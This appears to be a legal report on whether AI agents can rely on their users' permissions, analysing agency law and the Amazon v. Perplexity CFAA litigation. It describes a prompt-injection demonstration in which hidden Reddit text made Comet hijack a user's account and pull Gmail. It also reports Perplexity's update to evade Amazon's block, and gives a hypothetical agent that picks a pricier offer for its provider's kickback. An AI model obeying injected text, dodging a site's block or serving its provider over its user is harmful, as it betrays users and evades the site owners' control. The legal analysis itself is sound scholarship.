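# Do AI agents inherit the legal privileges and exemptions of the people they serve?

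## What it means to act for someone in law

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that performs tasks on a person's instructions, such as browsing, buying, recording or opening files. The person is the user, and the company that builds or runs the software is the provider. Much of the processing usually happens on the provider's servers. Users often hold legal permissions that providers lack, and courts have only begun to decide whether such a permission still covers an act when software running on someone else's servers carries it out.

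Suppose a homeowner is in a dispute with a builder over a bathroom and gives the paperwork to an AI agent. The homeowner asks the agent to log in to an online shop and fetch the receipt for the tiles, summarise a paywalled newspaper article about the builder, record the homeowner's next phone call with the builder, and turn all of it into notes for a lawyer.

The homeowner is allowed to do each of these things because of facts particular to the homeowner. The shop gave the homeowner an account and a password. The newspaper sold the homeowner a subscription, and copyright law allows some copying by readers themselves. Under American federal law and the law of most states, a party to a phone call may record it without telling the other side, while an outsider who taps the line commits a crime. A client may also keep confidential talks with a lawyer out of court, a right called evidentiary privilege,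 but can lose that right by letting outsiders hear or read them.

The AI model, though, typically runs in the provider's data centre, so the shop's account page, the text of the article, the builder's voice and the draft notes all pass through the provider's machines. The provider has no account at the shop and no subscription to the newspaper. It took no part in the call, and it is neither the lawyer nor the client.

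In the law of torts (civil wrongs such as trespass), a privilege is a legal permission to do what would otherwise be a wrong, for instance walking onto another person's land. The rules on when one person may use another's privilege belong to the law of agency, and they developed around human helpers.

### Principals, legal agents and authority

*Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which one undertakes, by mutual consent, to act on behalf of the other and subject to the other's control. The person who acts is the agent, and the other is the principal. This report says "legal agent" where "agent" might suggest software.

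American courts rely heavily on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. Its Restatements are not statutes, but DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, credits the three on agency (1933, 1958 and 2006) with bringing the states' rules together. Section 1.01 of the Third Restatement describes agency as a fiduciary relationship, which means the legal agent must put the principal's interests before its own.

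A legal agent's actual authority determines what it may do for the principal. Under section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to take that action. Principals don't spell out every step of a job, so section 2.02 extends this authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a free teaching text, gives the example of a driver taking a package across the country for a principal, who may buy petrol on the principal's account but not a games console.

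A harder example in the same text concerns a photographer whose business manager may endorse and deposit cheques. One magazine's cheque has a term on the back under which endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. The manager believes she is authorised only to bank the money, so under the test in section 2.01 she has no actual authority to give up the photographer's claims. An AI agent that clicks "I agree" to get a receipt puts its user in much the same position.

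Authorizing someone to act for a principal does not expand what the principal may do. If a homeowner tells a friend to fetch a ladder from a neighbour's locked shed, the instruction gives the friend no right to enter the shed. Likewise, a user's instruction to an AI agent can pass on a permission the user holds, if that kind of permission is transferable, but it cannot create one.

A legal agent owes the principal loyalty in return for the power to act. Under sections 8.01 to 8.05, the agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. It may not take side payments from third parties, deal with the principal on behalf of an adverse party, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for its own ends. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than $500. The AI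 agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the more expensive offer because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. A human shopper who did this for the user would have breached the duty of loyalty, and the user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

The rule on confidential information applies most directly to the homeowner's errand. If the provider is a legal agent, it may not use the notes about the builder for its own purposes unless the homeowner consents. Section 8.06 requires the legal agent to act in good faith and disclose the material facts when obtaining that consent. The consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that one could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A sentence deep in the terms of service may not meet that standard.

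### Why software is an instrument and its provider may be a legal agent

Software cannot be a legal agent. The definition in section 1.01 of the Third Restatement of Agency requires two persons, and the one who acts must consent to the role. A legal agent also owes duties that a court can enforce against it, with damages if necessary. A program cannot consent in this sense, and it owns nothing with which to pay damages. The Restatement's commentary therefore classes a computer program as an instrumentality of the person who uses it, as a telephone or an adding machine would be.

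Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, as Desai and Riedl (2026) recount in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*.

Two American statutes nevertheless use the phrase "electronic agent", but to describe a kind of tool. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets such programs form a contract with each other or with an individual. In Connecticut's version, which Ayres and Balkin (2024) quote in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, two programs can do so "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from denying legal effect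 to a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Neither provision gives a program or its provider a right to enter an account, copy an article or record a call.

The provider is in a different position, because a company is a person in law. It can consent, and a court can make it pay. *Agents Aren't Agents* (2026), a position paper by Inyoung Cheong and co-authors, describes an invented literary agency, LitAI, which uses AI agents to pitch new authors to hundreds of publishers. LitAI may well be the author's legal agent. A traveller who asks an airline's own AI agent to book a seat has no legal agent, because the software acts for the airline. The traveller is at most the third party on the other side of the deal.

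Most consumer AI agents fall somewhere between these two examples because users only partly control them. DeMott explains that a principal must have the power to give interim instructions and to end the legal agent's authority. A user can do both by typing, but the provider's standing instructions override the user's, and customers cannot tell the provider how to run its servers.

Providers may also state in their terms that they are nobody's agent. According to DeMott, courts do not treat such labels as decisive. If the purpose of the agreement is to let one party take legally significant action for the other, under the other's control, a disclaimer does not remove the fiduciary duties. A contract can, however, narrow the scope of those duties. An auction house is the legal agent of the person who consigns a painting to it, but its standard contract may let it cancel the sale against that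 person's wishes if it fears a claim from the buyer. A provider could include similar terms.

The provider often relies on another company, for example when an app maker rents its AI model from a developer. Under section 3.15, a legal agent may appoint a subagent only if it has actual or apparent authority to do so, and it remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Several companies can therefore act for one user if the first has authority to appoint the others.

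### Borrowing the principal's privilege

The Georgia Code (2020), under *Individual Liability of Agent by Undertaking, When Exceeding Authority, and for Tort*, makes every legal agent responsible for his own tort "whether acting by command of his principal or not". The first Restatement (1933) has the same general rule in section 343, but makes an exception for a legal agent who is exercising a privilege of the principal. Under section 345, a legal agent may do what would otherwise be a tort if the principal is "privileged to have an agent do it" and has authorised the act. The Second Restatement (1958) kept the rule and the exception under the same section numbers.

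Under section 345, the principal must be free to have somebody else do the act, not just free to do it personally.

A dispute over trees shows how a legal agent can pass this test. In August 1950, Theodore and Eleanor Warffemius signed a fifteen-dollar easement that let an electricity co-operative run a power line across their land in Maryland and cut the trees in its way. The co-operative hired a contractor, the Ivy H. Smith Company, to clear the route. The co-operative then moved the line because it could not get every signature it needed for the neighboring property, but its engineer left the old stakes in place. In November, the contractor's crew followed those stakes and cleared a strip of the couple's land 100 feet wide and 300 feet long. The couple sued the contractor for trespass, and a jury awarded them $2,000.

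The Court of Appeals of Maryland reversed in *Ivy H. Smith Co. v. Warffemius* (1953). The couple argued that their written consent did not extend to the contractor. But they would have had no claim if the co-operative had entered and done the same cutting itself, and the court held that the contractor was "covered with the same mantle of immunity as the principal".

Much of the opinion concerns why the contractor counted as a legal agent. The judges were willing to assume that it was an independent business in most of its work, but it followed the co-operative in choosing where to cut. The co-operative had the route surveyed and staked, supplied the blueprints and decided when work should start and stop. The contract required written notice before any cutting, and the contractor had at best some numbered stakes and matching blueprints. The judges nevertheless found authority in the way the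 two sides had worked together for about two months. A provider could similarly argue that the user chooses where the AI agent goes, and that a typed request is better evidence of authority than numbered stakes.

A website that objects to a customer's AI agent makes much the same argument as the Warffemiuses, that it gave permission to the customer and not to the customer's helper. But the precedent is weaker for websites, because a co-operative can't do physical work itself, and an easement that excluded hired crews would have been worthless to it. A shop account is still useful to an adult who has to type the password in person, so a court could more easily read the permission as personal.

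The Supreme Court of Minnesota gave the reason for the rule in *Harding v. Ohio Cas. Ins* (1950). A private detective lost his licence when an insurer withdrew from the bond that the licence depended on. He sued the insurer and the agents who had handled the withdrawal, alleging malice. The court held that the insurer had an absolute right to withdraw and that its agents could not be liable for carrying out the withdrawal, because in law their act was the insurer's act. It added that a legal agent is still liable for separate torts of its own, such as assault, libel or conversion (wrongly taking or using another's goods). By that reasoning, a provider that fetches the homeowner's receipt could rely on the homeowner's right to fetch it, but that right would not cover going back into the account to gather the shop's prices for the provider's own business.

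Section 347 applies the same idea to immunities, except those "personal to the principal". The Maryland judges cited an Oregon case in which a car owner let a guest drive, and another guest sued them both after an accident. A statute protected the owner from such claims unless there was gross negligence, and the Oregon court gave the guest who was driving the same protection.

These sections are from the Second Restatement, which the American Law Institute's catalogue entry *Agency* describes as "completely superseded" by the Third. A lawyer stating the rule today therefore does better to cite the decisions that applied it.

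The rule does not apply to personal acts. Under section 3.04(3) of the Third Restatement, if an act is not delegable, a legal agent's performance of it does not count as performance by the principal. An American voter cannot send a friend to vote in her name in a public election, however clear her instructions. A witness cannot have someone else swear his oath, because the oath is meant to expose the person who testifies to a perjury charge. *Appointment Of Agent For Illegal Purposes*, an old textbook chapter on the site Chest of Books, adds official duties as another example and attributes such exclusions to public policy.

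Public policy limits on which acts can be delegated vary. Shareholders routinely vote by proxy, and the Third Restatement has rules for it. Britain lets some voters appoint a proxy in parliamentary elections. A legislature or court has to decide for each act whether it can be delegated. Few of the people who wrote the permissions in the homeowner's errand had software in mind.

### Two readings of the same errand

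Lawyers can describe what happened on the errand in two ways. One is the tool reading, in which the user performs the act and the AI agent is only the instrument. On this reading, the homeowner logged in, read the article, recorded the call and wrote the notes. The provider, like a telephone maker, needs no permission of its own. The user's permission covers the act, but its limits apply too. If the builder was in a state where everyone on a call must agree to the recording, the homeowner may have broken the law.

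On the third-party reading, the provider itself performs the act or receives the information, so it needs its own permission. Without that permission, it has entered the shop's computers uninvited, copied the article without a licence or listened in on the call. The user may also breach the shop's terms by handing over the password, and a client who passes legal notes to an outsider may lose the secrecy that the law would have protected. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are litigating the first problem in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, and the second arose in *United States v. Heppner*, where a criminal defendant had used an AI system to work on his own case.

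The facts seldom settle which reading applies, because most products have some features of a tool and some of a third party. A program that runs wholly on the user's laptop and sends nothing out looks like a tool, while a service that stores the recording and reserves the right to train its models on it looks like a third party.

Under Section 345, one can accept that the provider acted without concluding that it needed its own permission. If the provider is the user's legal agent, and the user was free to have someone else do the act, the provider may rely on the user's privilege. It then owes the user the duties of a legal agent, including loyalty and confidentiality, which a mere toolmaker does not owe. Relying on the user's privilege also helps less with secrets than with trespass. A privilege to enter land is a defense to the claim that the entry was a tort. With the lawyer's notes,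 nobody accuses the provider of a tort, and the dispute is over whether the notes were still confidential after the provider received them.

### Whether agency law fits AI agents

Scholars disagree about how far this law should govern AI agents. Ayres and Balkin make the most use of it. Many legal rules depend on intent, which programs lack, so people who act through programs might escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They would also treat the people and companies that use the program as principals and hold them to objective standards such as reasonable care, so that nobody gets a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

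Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to equate software agents with legal agents. An agent in computer science is a tool that adds to a person's capacity, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. They fear that talk of software's intentions will lead to legal personhood for software, which would shield the companies behind it. They propose treating agency law as a list of harms for engineers to avoid. The interfaces through which programs send each other requests can limit what an AI agent can do, and developers can train the model to be loyal. The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Ayres and Balkin say outright that the programs are not the responsible actors, and Desai and Riedl acknowledge that their opponents' real concern is which human beings should be held responsible.

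According to Desai and Riedl, Noam Kolt also argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual means of disciplining human agents have no simple counterparts for AI agents, and he turns instead to broad principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Desai and Riedl agree that the usual means don't fit, but they object that Kolt's remedies give engineers nothing specific to build and that he neglects the people an agent deals with.

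*Agents Aren't Agents* objects to treating an AI agent as the user's legal agent because its loyalty is divided from the start. A human agent serves one principal and has to resist self-interest, while an AI agent follows rules from the firm that trained the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer who built the app and, last, the user. Undivided loyalty would be worse, since it would produce what Cheong and co-authors, borrowing a phrase, call an "AI henchman", which carries out illegal orders as readily as legal ones. The paper also rejects treating the software as the provider's subagent, because it can neither bear liability nor put the user's instructions first. The provider is then the only plausible legal agent, fully responsible for what its software does, though arbitration clauses and liability caps in the terms of service may leave the user with little to recover.

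These arguments weigh heavily against treating software as a legal agent, which the Restatement already rules out, but much less against treating the provider as one. They are also mostly about who pays when an AI agent does harm, which doesn't settle who may use a permission. Holding the user responsible for the AI agent's acts protects outsiders, but extending the user's permission to the provider can leave them worse off. The shop, the newspaper and the builder each dealt with the homeowner, and none of them agreed to deal with the company whose servers did the work.

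## Logging in to a user's account: Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon made this objection in court in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose software shops on Amazon.com through customers' accounts. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The customers had given the software access to their accounts, but Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it off the site. A trial judge sided with Amazon in March 2026. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, sided with Perplexity. It was the first appeals court to rule on how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

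### What the Act forbids

The CFAA, which Congress passed in 1984, originally covered only government computers and those holding national security or financial data. It now covers any "protected computer", which includes any machine used in interstate commerce, and so practically every website. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year through a violation can also sue.

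Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit's opinion, lists five things that Amazon had to prove:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The computer was a protected one.
5. The losses came to at least $5,000 within a year.

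Amazon had little difficulty showing the last three to the trial judge. Its servers are protected computers, a customer's account page contains information, and its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Perplexity's software. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on the losses. The companies mostly disputed access and authorization.

The Supreme Court had interpreted both terms in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but his department's policy forbade using it for this purpose. The Court held that he had not broken the CFAA. Under the Court's reading, a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, or a particular part of it, regardless of any rule about their purpose. Lawyers call this the "gates-up-or-down" test. The Court also described access as entering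 a system or a part of one, such as a file or folder.

The lawyer Zefang Wu observes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that in most CFAA cases nobody disputes who accessed the computer. The sergeant, for example, sat at the keyboard himself. With an AI agent, a court has to decide whether the user or the agent's provider accessed the computer before it can apply the test, because the user may be authorized when the provider is not.

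Amazon also sued under the CDAFA, California's 1987 computer-access law. It applies to a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. Its definition of access is broader because it includes causing input to a computer.

### How the Assistant shops

Perplexity bought a browser company called Sidekick and released its own browser, Comet, in 2025. Comet runs on the user's computer, as Google Chrome does, and comes with an optional AI agent called the Assistant.

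Suppose the homeowner bought the tiles on Amazon, signs in to their account in Comet, and asks the Assistant to find the receipt. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the request. An AI model there works out the next step and sends back an instruction, such as to click on the list of past orders. Comet clicks, and Amazon sends it the next page. The process repeats with a new screenshot each time until the receipt is on the screen. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

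Amazon receives requests from the homeowner's own computer, with the cookie that marks the homeowner as signed in. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the technical blog Educated Guesswork, explains that cookies and passwords never need to leave that computer. But Perplexity does receive the contents of the pages, so a screenshot of the order history gives it whatever the homeowner can see there.

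Amazon also complained that the Assistant was disguised. Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Comet's string named Google Chrome, so Amazon could not tell from it when the Assistant was shopping. Educated Guesswork replies that these strings have been unreliable for years because websites use them to shut out unfamiliar browsers. Chrome's own string mentions Mozilla and Safari, and the browser Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's. That is a good defense of Comet as a browser, but it doesn't fully answer Amazon's complaint that it couldn't tell when software rather than a person was clicking.

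### From the ban to the reversal

Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its shop. Amazon repeated this after the Assistant started shopping there, and found a way to block it. According to *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Perplexity then released a software update to evade the block. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself. Amazon formally demanded that Perplexity stop, and then sued. In its complaint, quoted in JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*, Amazon calls Perplexity an intruder and argues that it makes no difference that the trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick".

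Amazon immediately asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts until trial and is granted only to a party likely to win. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California thought it a close call but granted the order on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The law firm Cooley explains in *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) that, under this reasoning, a website's ban can make an AI agent's access unlawful even with the user's permission. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy complained in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service* that her short order ignored the one new issue in the case, that the software acted on its users' behalf.

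The injunction never took effect. Chesney had suspended it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and two Ninth Circuit judges, Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay, then suspended it again, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). Three other judges heard the appeal in June, and on 4 August they lifted the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney.

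Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven of the court's judges. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the panel's ruling might "occupy the field" in an area with little other case law (Mealey's, *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

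Amazon soon tried again. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon was accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on what the panel believed about the traffic between the user's computer, Perplexity's servers and Amazon's. Amazon had also blocked Meta's Muse from its shop.

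### Why the court said the user entered

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Smith reads "whoever" to mean a person or a company. On his reading, the Assistant could not commit the offence itself because, however advanced it was, it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

That conclusion left open whose tool the Assistant was, so the panel next considered whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers. The panel decided that it had not. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but those activities "by themselves" did not amount to gaining entry. In the panel's view, the user had entered, with the Assistant's help.

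Smith spends only a few sentences on this step and relies mainly on the description of network traffic in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with the browser maker Mozilla and others. The description is accurate about which machines exchange data, but it omits that Perplexity's model chose most of the clicks.

The panel found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The same words in the CFAA govern both prosecutions and civil suits, so the rule helped Perplexity in this civil suit. The judges also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, a customer who told the Assistant to buy batteries was helping it do so and could face charges of conspiracy or aiding and abetting. The panel thought it unlikely that Congress had meant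 to expose ordinary shoppers to such charges.

The California claim failed for the same reason. The panel accepted that the state's definition of access might be broader. But the law applies to a person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and in the panel's view that person was the user.

The judges stressed that their ruling is narrow. It addresses who was likely to win on the evidence so far, and it covers one word in two statutes and one product as the filings described it. The panel did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or whether a provider might control an AI agent "in such a way as to gain entry" to a website's servers. Because it found no access by Perplexity, it also did not need to decide whose authorization would have counted.

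### Facebook v. Power Ventures

Chesney had relied on *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It offered users rewards for inviting others to join and, with their consent, had invitations sent to their friends within Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop, but it continued. The court held that Power had violated the CFAA because, after Facebook's demand, it needed permission both from the users, who controlled their pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

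That looks very much like Perplexity's position. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the rule that a website may revoke a third party's access even when users have willingly shared their passwords with that third party.

Smith writes that the cases differ in several respects, but he develops only one, which is that nobody had argued about access in 2016. The earlier judges "assumed without discussion" that Power had accessed Facebook's computers and focused on authorization. This distinction is weak because it explains why *Power Ventures* does not bind a later court on the meaning of access, but not why Power entered Facebook's computers and Perplexity did not enter Amazon's. Smith concedes that the earlier opinion implied that Power had entered Facebook's.

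A better distinction is that Power used its customers' accounts for a campaign to gain more customers, while Chesney found that Perplexity collected account data to carry out its users' requests. The panel described Power's campaign but gave its purpose no weight.

Perplexity's preferred precedent did not fit well either. In *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court found that a browser extension did not access Facebook's computers when it logged data that Facebook had sent to users during normal browsing. The panel pointed out that the Assistant appears to navigate the site as well as collect data passively.

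*Power Ventures* therefore remains the law in the Ninth Circuit. If a court treats a provider as having accessed a website, the provider still needs the website's permission as well as the user's, at least once the website has objected. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) approved of the August ruling but noted that it did not reject *Power Ventures* outright, which some had hoped it would do.

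### Van Buren and Rimini on the choice of software

If a court does reach the question of authorization, a provider can make two arguments from earlier cases. One relies on *Van Buren*. Wu argues that the customer had access to the account the whole time, since Amazon never cancelled the password and objected only to the software the customer used to log in. If the sergeant in *Van Buren* committed no federal crime by breaking his police department's rule on the purpose of his access, then a customer shouldn't commit one by breaking Amazon's rule on the method.

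However, the Supreme Court declined in a footnote to say whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. Amazon had put up a technical barrier by blocking the Assistant. Wu calls this block "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code", because it did not check whether the visitor had a valid account. A judge could just as reasonably say that a barrier in code is the clearest kind of gate.

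The other argument comes from *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision under the California law and a similar statute. Rimini sold technical support to companies that had licensed Oracle's software. It used its own automated tools to download support materials for them, which Oracle's terms of use prohibited. The court held that taking data by a forbidden method did not break the California law if taking it was generally permitted. It distinguished *Power Ventures* on the ground that Rimini's customers were entitled to the materials.

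*Rimini* is the closest precedent to the rule in section 345 of the old Restatements, under which a legal agent may borrow the principal's privilege. Rimini did the downloading with its own tools and relied on what its customers were allowed to do, and the court did not need to treat the customers as having done it themselves. An AI provider could make the same argument. Smith's opinion does not mention the case, presumably because the panel did not go beyond the question of access. *Rimini* is also limited as a precedent because the court did not interpret the CFAA and the case concerned materials that Oracle had agreed to supply to paying licensees.

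### An agent on the provider's own computer

Many AI agents don't run in the user's browser. OpenAI, as quoted by Wu, says its ChatGPT agent carries out tasks "using its own virtual computer". With such an agent, the browser that opens the shop's page runs in the provider's data centre. If the homeowner signs in to the shop through that browser, the account's cookie is stored on the provider's machine, and the request for the tile receipt comes from there too.

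In such a case, the provider's computer would communicate directly with the shop's, so the fact that decided the August ruling would be missing. It would be natural to describe that communication as "entering a computer system." A court that took the panel's reasoning literally could find that the provider had accessed the shop's servers. *Power Ventures* would then apply, and the homeowner's consent would not be enough once the shop had objected.

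The provider could still argue that the homeowner enters by remote control, much as an office worker can log in to a work computer from home. Lenity would also favor the provider, since treating it as a criminal could again make the homeowner an accomplice. But the panel deliberately left room for a different answer, and a provider that ignored a shop's demand to stop would take a serious risk.

It would be odd for so much to depend on where the browser runs. The homeowner gives the same instruction in both cases, and the shop serves the same pages. Educated Guesswork shows that the location of the machines is a poor guide to who is visiting the site. Perplexity could ship a smaller AI model inside Comet and run it entirely on the customer's computer, and Amazon would object just as much. Conversely, a company could route its own traffic through a customer's browser and use the customer's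 login for purposes the customer never asked for. The requests would then come from the customer's computer, but most technical people would say the company was visiting the site.

The one advantage of a test based on location is that location is easy to prove. The provider knows where it runs its own software, so Wu's argument that nobody can see which machine is running it at the moment of access may hold for the user but not for the provider. A test based on control or purpose would be fairer but would lead to longer trials.

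### Amazon's objections and the replies

In its request for a rehearing, Amazon disputes the finding that the user chose to enter. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* reports Amazon's example of a user who types only "order paper towels". Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, uses the login stored in the browser and clicks through the account pages. This user never decided to visit Amazon, so Amazon argues that Perplexity "made all the decisions and took all the actions".

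This is a good argument against calling the Assistant a mere tool, since a tool such as a telephone doesn't choose whom to ring. It is a weaker argument for liability, because people often leave such choices to the helpers they hire. A human helper sent to buy paper towels would have authority to go into a shop, because doing so is incidental to the errand. The example therefore moves Perplexity closer to the position of a legal agent, which may be able to rely on the customer's permission. The example also doesn't cover the case of the homeowner, who named the shop.

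At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer made the related argument that the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer, so "there's no way in which it is only the user accessing". Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity runs the model on its own servers for commercial reasons and could do otherwise. That is true, but the lawyer claimed only that the user and Perplexity enter together. The CFAA's wording does not obviously exclude joint access. Smith says little about it in the opinion and treats access as something that either the user or Perplexity does.

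EFF welcomed the ruling as technically and legally correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. It also objects to companies using the CFAA to threaten developers. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, were more concerned about other people who might be liable under Amazon's reading of the law. They argue in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that such liability would discourage journalism and research. Their concern is well founded if a website owner's objection is enough to make a visit a crime, because journalists often investigate companies that don't want to be investigated.

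Amazon also says that AI agents endanger its customers. A web page can contain hidden text that an AI model mistakes for its user's instructions. This is called prompt injection, and nobody has a complete defense against it. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser maker, in which a user asked Comet to summarize a Reddit page. Hidden instructions on the page let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and extract email from the user's Gmail.

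The panel nevertheless found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the risks in its expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said it had dealt with any such risks and that the expert had been unable to reproduce the problems fully. The judges were also unpersuaded that the Assistant spoils the shopping experience by missing the best price or delivery option, since customers had chosen to use it. Amazon's interests also differ from its customers' here, because sellers pay Amazon to place sponsored products high in its search results, and an AI agent can ignore them.

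Amazon's remaining argument is that website owners should be able to decide which AI agents enter their systems. Trade bodies for retailers, airlines, news publishers and software companies also have an interest in this question and filed briefs in the appeal. Wu responds that Amazon's own "Buy for Me" feature buys goods from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. Some brands have complained that it lists their products without permission. If any website could create federal liability by objecting, Amazon would be exposed to the same claim.

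### What Amazon can still do through its terms of service

In a footnote, the panel said its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through "private terms of service for its users". Amazon's Conditions of Use already require AI agents to identify themselves and let Amazon close the account of a customer who breaks the rules. Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that Amazon had closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

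The ruling therefore moves some of the legal risk from Perplexity to its users. The most realistic danger is that Amazon will close the homeowner's account, leaving them unable to manage orders and returns there, possibly during a dispute in which the receipts matter. Amazon could also sue for breach of contract, but a single customer who fetched a receipt has caused it hardly any loss, and suing customers is bad for business.

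It is less clear whether Amazon could use the computer-crime laws against the homeowner. Eric Goldman, the law professor on whose blog McCarthy wrote, raises the possibility in comments on the ruling. If the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers, the user needs authorization. The homeowner has a valid account, and under *Van Buren* breaking a rule about how to use it would probably not end that authorization, although the Supreme Court's footnote on contracts leaves some doubt. The panel's alarm at prosecuting shoppers makes such a claim even less likely to succeed. The position would change if Amazon closed the account and the homeowner found a way back in, because neither the homeowner nor any helper would then have authorization.

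Goldman sees no easy solution. If every website can set binding conditions on the software its visitors use, ordinary people will break rules they have never read. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a site that bans ad blockers and then sues a browser company for building one in. But Amazon said very clearly that it did not want the Assistant on its site, and Goldman wonders why the law should not support that wish.

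Perplexity isn't safe from other claims. Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 case about software that brokers used to buy up scarce event tickets. As he understands the murky facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman suggests that a provider of AI agents could likewise become the legally responsible party if it helps its users enough, though no court has yet identified how much help is enough. Courts have the same difficulty deciding whether the provider or the user acted in copyright cases, such as *Cablevision*, which concerned remote video recorders.

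### Whose permission should count

Orin Kerr, a law professor who has written extensively about the CFAA, would decide cases about shared passwords by agency law. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, Kerr (2026) repeats a test he first proposed ten years earlier. Someone who receives a password from an account holder is authorized if and only if they are acting as the account holder's agent. He compares this to an employer who gives an employee the key to his house so the employee can feed the pets. The employee may enter and feed them, but may not go through the desk.

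Wu adapts this test to AI providers and adds a presumption that an AI agent carrying out a user's task has the user's authorization, wherever its servers are. The website could overcome the presumption by showing that a particular visit served the provider's own ends. The user's authorization would cover buying the paper towels and sending screenshots to the provider in order to buy them, but not using the same login to collect the shop's prices for the provider's own business. Wu supports the distinction with a California wiretap case in which a vendor recorded a party's communications but did not use the data for its own purposes, and the court treated the vendor as an extension of that party. Courts have since divided over the test.

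On these facts, Kerr's test and Wu's presumption would probably both favour Perplexity, and both would apply equally to an agent on a virtual computer. They also explain *Power Ventures* better than the Ninth Circuit did, because Power was running its own campaign. They differ mainly over the burden of proof. Wu puts it on the website, which cannot see what the user asked for. Wu says the website can study the requests that reach its servers and get the rest of the evidence from the provider once a lawsuit is under way. A website would often have to sue before it could find out whether it had a case.

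Mixed motives are a problem for both. Suppose the AI agent buys the towels from a seller who pays the provider a commission, as in Riedl and Desai's example of disloyalty. The visit served both the user's errand and the provider's own interest, but Wu's rule removes the presumption only for access that served the provider's ends "rather than the user's errand". Training an AI model on the screenshots afterwards raises a similar problem, since the visit itself was for the user. Wu would leave such matters to privacy and consumer law, which protect the customer but do little for the shop.

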